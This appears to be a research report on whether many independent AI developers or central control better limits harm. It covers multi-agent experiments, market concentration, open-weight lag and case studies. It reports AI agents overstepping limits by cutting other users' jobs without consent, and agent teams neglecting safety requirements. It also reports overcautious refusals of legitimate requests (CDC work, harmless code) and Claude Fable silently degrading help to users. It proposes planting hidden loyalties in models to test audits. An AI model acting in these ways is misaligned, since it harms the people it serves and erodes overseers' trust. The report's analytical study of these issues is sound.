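In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Chance decides which firm goes first, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The theorem needs two conditions:

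1. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is on average better than the second choice in that ranking. The firm that hires second therefore gains from a fresh opinion.
2. The second firm does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because a weaker rival more often leaves a good candidate behind.

Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally choose, even though both would do better if neither used it.

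A made-up example shows how this happens. One of eleven candidates is outstanding and the other ten are ordinary. A human evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, each is equally likely to rank that candidate in any of the other ten places.

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the outstanding candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person first or second, which has a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 73%. If both use their own evaluators, the first firm hires that person half the time, and when it doesn't, the second has a slightly better than even chance, so together they succeed about 75% of the time. Each firm's chance is half the total, or 36.5% with the algorithm and 37.6% without it. But if only one firm gave up the algorithm, its chance would fall to 32.6%, so neither does.

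The loss in this example is small, and it disappears once the algorithm is right more than 72.5% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%, and show that there is no loss under some ways of modelling the errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the damage in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical reply, accepts that several algorithms provide better information than a single one that is only about as good as each of them.

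Kim and colleagues simulated job markets using real résumés. Firms that all used the same model made worse hires than firms that used different ones. Firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models were more alike than a random selection, so accuracy mattered as well as variety. Similar models also left more applicants without any interview. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When 20 different models chose whom to interview, about 20% got none, although some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

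This supports a reasonable argument for central control. If one authority's model were much better than any rival model, people might get better answers from it on most ordinary tasks.

### Groups of AI agents

Separate systems can also do badly because nobody coordinates them. Two studies from late 2026 compared groups of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) with a single agent that did the whole job or served everyone.

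Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, built each team from copies of one model and repeated the tests with five Claude models, usually about 30 times per arrangement. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the result showed which one the agents sacrificed.

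One agent wrote the program alone, while in each team a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models, and only 1 and 5 points for the weakest two. But on the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

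Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part, so the teams tested the whole program less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker in the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was having the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent the responsibility and power to make the whole program meet them.

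In the other study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent served a different person. The agents had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes, or a group order or booking. The researchers compared them with one coordinator that served everybody. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement.

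The coordinator did better in all four settings. When agents shared a computing budget and could message one another, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the coordinator. Agents in larger groups were often passive. With GPT-5.6-sol, 82% of agents took some action in groups of four, but only 25% did in groups of sixteen. In the group orders, agents often placed the order before reading a message about what somebody wanted.

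Most of these failures could be fixed without merging the agents. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a coordinator working under the original instructions. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran the episodes that had failed. A rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the Opus 5 failures, while rerunning them without the rule fixed 46%. In the software queue, telling the Opus 5 agents which changes mattered most worked about as well as appointing a leader. Separate agents needed rules or shared priorities, and sometimes someone in charge of safety. This fits protected plurality better than a market with no rules. But the shared platforms had an owner who could impose the rules, and rival companies or states may not have one.

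### From laboratory tasks to firms and states

Both studies of AI groups compared dividing work with keeping it together, and neither tested independent sources in the sense that matters for plurality. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams were copies of one developer's model working towards a common goal, and Paliskara and colleagues also report their results one model at a time.

The coordinator was also unusually trustworthy, since it received everyone's requests and had no interests of its own. These experiments therefore measure the benefits of central coordination without its most feared danger, a coordinator that pursues its own interests. A group can also score well while treating some people unfairly. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher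 than runs without it.

Firms can coordinate through prices, contracts, courts and reputations, which the agents lacked. Nobody paid for the computing budget the agents shared, so there was no price to discourage waste, and Hayek considered that role of prices essential. But firms have reasons to conceal their faults, which a cooperative programming team does not, so it is hard to say whether they would coordinate better or worse than the agents. States are even harder to compare with the agents, because no authority above states can reliably enforce an agreement.

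The evidence on shared mistakes transfers better to firms, since many of them use these same models or their successors. It gives less reason to hope that competitors will catch one another's errors. It has less bearing on whether a rival company would refuse to help with a coup, since that depends on who owns and commands the rival's systems. It is partly relevant to hidden loyalties. There is no reason to expect a second developer's model to share a loyalty that somebody secretly trained into the first, but it may share whatever weakness makes that loyalty hard to detect. A useful experiment would plant a hidden loyalty in one company's model and test whether another company's model finds it more often than the first company's own auditing system does.

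## How many independent AI sources exist today

Using one company's AI to check another's requires at least two independent companies. Dozens of companies sell useful AI services, but only two to four train the most capable models, and almost all of those models run on chips from a single manufacturer.

### From chip factories to finished products

An AI service depends on several industries. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes them. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent out time on them to developers, who train models that other companies turn into products. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a legal study, divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and describes the chip layer as "extremely concentrated". *Sovereign AI*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog,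 places TSMC and Nvidia at the foundation of the industry and advises most companies not to compete at that level.

In the table below, a serious supplier is one that a large customer could realistically move demanding work to. This definition requires judgement, so the counts are approximate.

| Layer | Serious suppliers | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | 1 (TSMC), with Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC behind | The most advanced chip-printing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes |
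| Chip design | About 5: Nvidia, well ahead of AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei | TSMC, or mainly SMIC in Huawei's case |
| Cloud computing | 3 very large (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) and several smaller | Chips, many of them Nvidia's, and electricity |
| Frontier training | 2 to 4: Anthropic, OpenAI, usually Google, perhaps Meta | Chips, data centres and billions of dollars |
| Open-weight models near the frontier | About 5: Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Amazon | Chips or rented compute, and for some, possibly, closed models' answers |
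| Services to users | Dozens | Someone else's model, in most cases, and a cloud company |

The number of companies that train frontier models depends on the cut-off. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, and in May 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored 159, 157, 156 and 155. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152. The margins of error overlap, so the line between the frontier and the rest is not sharp. Benaich counts three leading companies and Parekh two. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are all American, so the US government can restrict them all.

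Some of these companies also depend on one another. Google competes with Anthropic, rents computing power to it and owns part of it. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI and one of its cloud suppliers.

A supplier's power over its customers takes effect faster in some layers than in others. A chip already in a data centre keeps working if its maker stops deliveries, so a chip embargo mostly prevents growth. A cloud company can cut off a customer the same day. So although TSMC is the hardest supplier to replace, cloud companies are a more immediate threat to a service that is already running.

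In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a map of the industry by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen. They drew on 36 interviews with people who build or study alternatives, and on nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacture and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist in every other part of the industry. They also argue that these alternatives do not need to match the frontier. This is encouraging for a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines, but less so for anyone who wants a check on the most powerful AI, because frontier training remains concentrated. The map also shows only that alternatives work, not that they are widely used or competitive on price, and the builders themselves wrote its three case studies.

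### Market shares and who compiled them

Three providers account for about 88% of US businesses' use of AI models through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). An API (application programming interface) lets one company's software send requests to another's. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the article, credits the figure to Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and would gain if customers became uneasy about closed ones.

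*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), which Menlo published in December 2025, estimates that Anthropic had 40% of the market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, with the remaining 12% spread over Meta, Cohere, Mistral and smaller providers. Tully, Redfern and colleagues surveyed 495 US decision-makers in November 2025 and asked how much of their AI work went to each model. They weighted the answers by the size of each company's operations and compared the results with public financial reports. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which it ranked first.

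*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by OpenAI investor a16z, gives OpenAI the largest share of spending, about 56%. The 100 chief information officers surveyed expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Each investor found that a company it had invested in was in the lead, but a16z's expected shares add up to 89%, almost exactly Menlo's total, so the combined share of the three companies is more credible than either ranking.

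Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Menlo's three largest shares give

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770.

The other 12% adds almost nothing to the index if many tiny firms share it, and 144 if one firm holds it all, so the index lies between 2,770 and 2,914. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold at 2,500, which this market would also exceed. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.5. The shares that a16z's respondents expected give an index of at least 3,457, equivalent to fewer than three equal-sized firms.

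The market may also have become more concentrated during 2025. Earlier that year, Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated shares of 32% for Anthropic, 25% for OpenAI, 20% for Google, 9% for Meta and 1% for DeepSeek, which give a concentration index of about 2,130. The comparison is rough because that survey measured usage and the later one approximated spending.

The leader can change even in a concentrated market. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27% in two years. But only 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year, according to Menlo's press release *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2025). This suggests that the shares shifted more because of new spending than because dissatisfied customers left. The fall in OpenAI's share is therefore weaker evidence that people can easily leave a provider that treats them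 badly.

The index leaves out consumers and other countries, and because it roughly follows spending, it understates the importance of cheap models. Open-weight models had 11% of the market Menlo measured. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes an open model that costs 30% as much as one of Anthropic's best models and scores two points lower. If all open-weight models were that much cheaper, their 11% of spending would pay for about 29% of the text that models process.

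Use of open-weight models has also grown since Menlo's survey. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Fireworks, which runs these models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. That was twice what OpenAI's API had handled in late March. But like the Gonka network, Fireworks relies on other developers for the leading models it runs.

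### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The usual measure of an open-weight model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. If each new model starts L days behind and the next one arrives T days later, the lag runs from L to L + T, with an average of

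L + T/2.

If each new model were 64 days behind at release (L = 64) and a new one came out every 180 days, users would be 154 days behind on average.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than the three months it found for 2023 to late 2025. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is better by more than statistical error. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag becomes six months. Epoch AI also thinks its figures may be too low, because the leading companies do not release all their best models, and because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which developers can prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, supports the second reason. It estimated a gap of four to six months on public tests and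 eight to ten on private ones.

Government testers have found lags in the same range. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025. In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a newer Z.ai model was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks in October. These figures show no clear trend, and the testers used different methods.

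How much this lag matters depends on what the model is used for. Cloutier and colleagues think the latest open models can do much of the coding work that made Anthropic's fortune, so a business can probably manage with one. Someone who wants to audit the newest closed model, or defend against its abilities, needs an AI of similar strength now, but the average gap Epoch AI found was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

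### Why open-weight models are less independent than they look

People who have downloaded a model can keep it, but they rely on its developer for a better one. To build better models, the Chinese companies that lead in open weights may depend on the United States for closed models to learn from and chips to train on.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many requests, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

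On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, September 2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

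Moonshot had also faced the charge in July, after it released Kimi K3. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business sales, replied that K3's gains came mainly from the company's own design, not from copying. Lü Qian quotes him in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist of another Chinese AI company, told Lü that distillation was a normal way to build on earlier work and that a blanket ban would confuse research with theft.

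The dispute is partly about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. American models refuse many requests of this kind, which would leave few answers to copy. But the model could also be behind because its developer put less work into cyber skills. Outsiders cannot easily determine how much distillation contributed, because none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla reviewed came with a full account of its training data.

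If distillation matters a lot, a closed company that learned to block it would slow its open rivals but would not affect the models they had already published.

The dependence on chips is easier to establish. US rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this too. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says it is meant to stop companies from getting round existing export limits through remote computing (BIS, 2026).

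Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). In the formula above, lengthening T from 180 to 365 days would raise the average lag from 154 days to about 247, even if each new model still started only 64 days behind. Yicai reported that a compute shortage had already led Moonshot to stop accepting new consumer subscriptions in July, before the rule.

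The rule also affects possible AI sources outside China. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now requires a licence, though qualifying users with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt. A developer in Singapore may therefore need American permission that an American-owned competitor in the same city does not.

Supporters of such rules reasonably reply that slowing the followers also slows the spread of dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 helped the government testers with offensive cyber operations without refusing, and CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards. The rules thus reduce one danger of having many developers, but also weaken some of the strongest alternatives to the American companies.

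### Training spread over many sites

Training a frontier model has usually required a huge number of chips in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) examines two ways of spreading the work out. In distributed training, one company uses several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. This helps the largest companies get past local limits on electricity, but adds no independent source. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers and no central body coordinates them, which could add an independent source.

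Both methods give each site its own copy of the model and a different part of the training data. The sites then combine what their copies have learned and keep training. This used to require extremely fast connections between chips, but newer methods cut communication, often by as much as a factor of 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. The sites training a model called INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

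By mid-2025, startups had used these methods to train models with about 10 billion parameters, using chips on different continents. Amazon Ergo, by comparison, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. The startups' models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, and no project was yet fully decentralised. Volunteers provided the scientific project Folding@home with about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, but AI training makes very different demands on hardware.

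Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any improvement that decentralised projects discover and can better afford expensive hardware. Decentralised groups might do better at adapting existing models, which requires less communication, but they would then rely on whoever trained the original. Even a successful network would probably add only one source, since all its contributors would be training the same model. It would also still need chips from the same few makers.

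Such a network would still be independent in an unusual way. It would have no central operator, so no company or government would have an obvious way to switch it off, even if its model turned out to be dangerous.

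## Cases in which a government or company used its control over AI

Having several AI suppliers protects people only if they can switch to another when someone misuses control over the first. In four recent cases, a government or company used its control over AI, and in a fifth, nobody could control a model any longer.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically or see how the military used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In late 2025 the department demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions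 but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the company as the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, and said that otherwise the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

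Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies stopped using Claude within hours. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, one of which defines this as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system.

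The government later interpreted the ban more narrowly. Its lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary. Amodei (2026) had read the official letter similarly in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had given it no proper hearing. She struck down one designation and blocked the wider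 bans, but noted that the department was free to choose another vendor.

The appeals court in Washington then upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, Defense News reported on September 25 (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

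The two rulings differ on how dangerous Anthropic's limits were. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The majority in Washington took seriously the possibility that overly constrained models would shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail. Both can be right, because a model can refuse a request without its developer doing anything. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The risk of such refusals is a reason to test a model or buy a different one, but it hardly supports treating the developer as a saboteur.

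OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says it excludes mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI relies partly on running the model in the cloud with its own safety filters and keeping its staff involved. The written clause on weapons is narrower than OpenAI's stated principle, because it applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company, and said it opposed the label on Anthropic.

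On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight suppliers for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which has absorbed the AI developer xAI), Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection. One stated aim is to prevent "AI vendor lock." Not all of the eight are independent sources of frontier models. Nvidia mainly designs chips, Oracle sells cloud computing, and Reflection had not publicly released a model, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth. Warren (2026) also complained that the department had not disclosed the contracts' terms, and suspected that it was using the other suppliers to press Anthropic into giving up its limits.

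Competition between suppliers therefore weakened the limits Anthropic wanted. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic for refusing and still get AI, because other companies were willing to supply it. A good argument for this arrangement is that elected officials, not company executives, should decide how a country fights. But it also means that one company's refusal does little to protect the people the military might watch, who have no say in which AI it uses. Davidson's point that a rival developer helps little when the government chooses the software applies here too.

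Other customers did help Anthropic withstand the pressure. The Decoder reported that consumers moved the Claude app past ChatGPT to first place in the App Store after OpenAI's deal. The government also kept dealing with Anthropic after calling it a threat. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. News reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Anthropic's new model, Mythos, so parts of the government apparently still wanted the company's best model even though the Pentagon could threaten to replace it as a supplier.

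### Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it designed to be less useful to people building competing frontier models. The policy covered work such as designing AI chips and building the software that trains a model across many machines. It appeared in the model's 319-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and safeguards. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the passage the day after the release under the heading "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know".

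Anthropic acted partly for safety reasons. Recent models can speed up their own development, and the company wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its ban on using Claude to build competing models. Secrecy makes a filter harder to evade, since someone who knows that it has blocked a request can disguise the next one. But secrecy also harms honest users, who may spend days looking for an error that Claude introduced or could have found. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, the affected tasks included debugging AI code, which many people do without trying to compete with Anthropic.

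Anthropic had decided this alone. Researchers had no formal way to appeal, but many complained publicly. By June 10, Goldman (2026) was reporting in Fortune that Anthropic had retreated. The company apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible, but it kept them, though Willison would have preferred that it remove them. Konwinski objected less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision "was theirs to make", and the reversal left that decision with Anthropic.

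Researchers could have used a rival's model or an open-weight one, which probably made the protest harder to ignore, especially as Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. But the system card mattered at least as much as the competition, because without it users might have spent months blaming their own code instead of considering another supplier.

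### Grok's political instructions

A company can change a chatbot's answers without retraining it by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions attached to each conversation. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

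In May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects on X, Musk's social network. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change. It promised tighter internal review and began publishing Grok's instructions, which was an improvement because outsiders could now compare versions.

In July 2025, xAI officially told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instruction and apologised, mainly blaming other instructions that it said had led Grok to imitate users' extremist posts. xAI could also push Grok's political answers in a direction, but not very precisely. The New York Times tested Grok on 41 political questions in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025) and found that, by July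 11, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them and to the left on about a third.

Anyone who disliked Grok's answers could switch to another chatbot. This was enough for people who used Grok as a private assistant, but it helped people on X much less, because Grok posts its replies there publicly. Someone who used only ChatGPT could still read an antisemitic post by Grok or be the subject of one. Users and journalists could object, and a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts after it insulted the country's president, but xAI did not need any outside body's approval for its next set of instructions. The episode also did not prevent the Pentagon from announcing an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million within a week of the posts about Hitler.

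### Registration in China

China's government limits what every supplier's generative AI may produce. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to subvert the state. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A 2024 technical standard sets a test for compliance, in which a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

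Companies and scholars could comment on the draft rules, and the final version was milder. It exempts AI that an organisation develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. Ordinary users have no practical way to challenge a refusal. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 services, so users had many suppliers, but all were subject to the same political limits. The leading American companies do not offer their chatbots in mainland China.

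In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. Censorship of the Chinese internet also affects the text that models learn from, so regulation may not explain the whole difference.

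A downloaded model runs without the filters on its developer's website but keeps the behavior trained into its weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek's R1 without those filters and found that it refused political prompts that other models answered. The security company CrowdStrike tested the downloadable R1 in 2025 and found that it refused about 45% of requests to write software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, though the programming was harmless.

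But people who have the weights can change them. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Other sources and open weights therefore considerably limit the effect of China's rules on people abroad. Inside China, someone with the skill and hardware can run an altered model privately, but a company cannot legally offer it to the public without registration.

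### Image models that nobody could recall

The freedom that let Perplexity retrain R1 also lets people adapt a model to hurt others. After developers published the weights of image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, users adapted them to make pictures of particular people, often sexual and without consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 such variants available to download. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants targeted women.

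This resulted from separate decisions by the developers who published the models, the thousands of users who made variants, and the websites that hosted them. Victims could ask a site to remove a picture or a variant, but that did not remove the copies on strangers' computers. In May 2025, pressure from payment companies led Civitai, a leading site for sharing such models, to ban those depicting real people. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on another site, Hugging Face, where users had re-uploaded them.

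Governments can still punish what people do with the models. The US Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove the images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not restrict the models that can generate them.

Closed models can be abused in the same way. In January 2026 Grok produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people on X. xAI could restrict the feature after the public and several governments objected, though many victims had already been harmed. The developers of Stable Diffusion and Flux, by contrast, can make their next models safer but cannot restrict the copies people already have.

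### When other sources limited the harm

| Case | Who could switch | Effect of other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic | The Pentagon, to other suppliers | Weakened Anthropic's limits, though other customers helped the company |
| Claude's hidden limits | Researchers, once they knew | Probably helped to bring about the reversal |
| Grok's instructions | Chatbot users, but not everyone who saw its posts | Helped people who used it privately |
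| Chinese registration | Mostly people outside China | Limited the harm abroad, much less at home |
| Deepfake image models | Not the victims | Made removal harder |

Other sources of AI helped most when the person harmed was also the person choosing the AI. A researcher who knew about Claude's limits could use another model, as could someone outside China who wanted to ask about Chinese politics. Other sources helped least when someone else made the choice. The woman in a deepfake did not choose the image model, and an American under surveillance would not choose the Pentagon's supplier. More suppliers can even make things worse for such people, because anyone who wants to harm them needs only one willing supplier.

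Switching suppliers does not protect people from these harms, so protection has to come from elsewhere, such as a court, a surveillance law, or a platform's duty to remove a picture. A supporter of central control could reasonably conclude that somebody must be able to stop every supplier at once. The best reply is that China's government used that power to restrict political speech.

Disclosure also affected how much outsiders could learn in several of the cases. Anthropic's system card and Grok's published instructions let them connect a model's behaviour with a company's decision. Because the Pentagon's contracts are undisclosed, it is hard to tell whether the eight suppliers each accepted different limits or, in practice, none.

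These five cases can't show how often having independent sources of AI limits harm. Even the count depends on whose harm matters. Other sources helped Anthropic's business but didn't protect the limits it defended, and they helped users of Chinese models in London more than those in Shanghai. If other sources clearly limited the harm in two of the five cases, and the cases were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 5% to 85%, which is too wide to be of much use.

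The cases in this section were chosen because they are well documented and illustrate different problems, so they are not a random sample. Cases in which other sources of AI quietly limited the harm rarely make news. If other sources limited the harm in 80 of 100 cases, but journalists reported only 4 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20, the published record would show a success rate of 4 in 14, or 29%, instead of the true 80%. The record can also overstate the success rate, because a company that secretly degrades its AI's answers and never documents it may leave no case to count.

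## What earlier technologies show about central control and regulation

The AI cases so far cover only a few years, too short a time to see how central control or regulation turns out. Older technologies have decades of records, but few were under anything close to central control, and none closely resembles AI.

### One institution for the world's rules

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of international treaties to ask whether the world needs a single institution for AI. The institution they consider would coordinate or regulate AI, not build it.

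The first argument for a single institution is that it would have more power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental policy has no comparable central body, and its treaties sometimes conflict. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction. But the WTO example also counts against a single institution, because the strength of the trade body made environmental treaties weaker.

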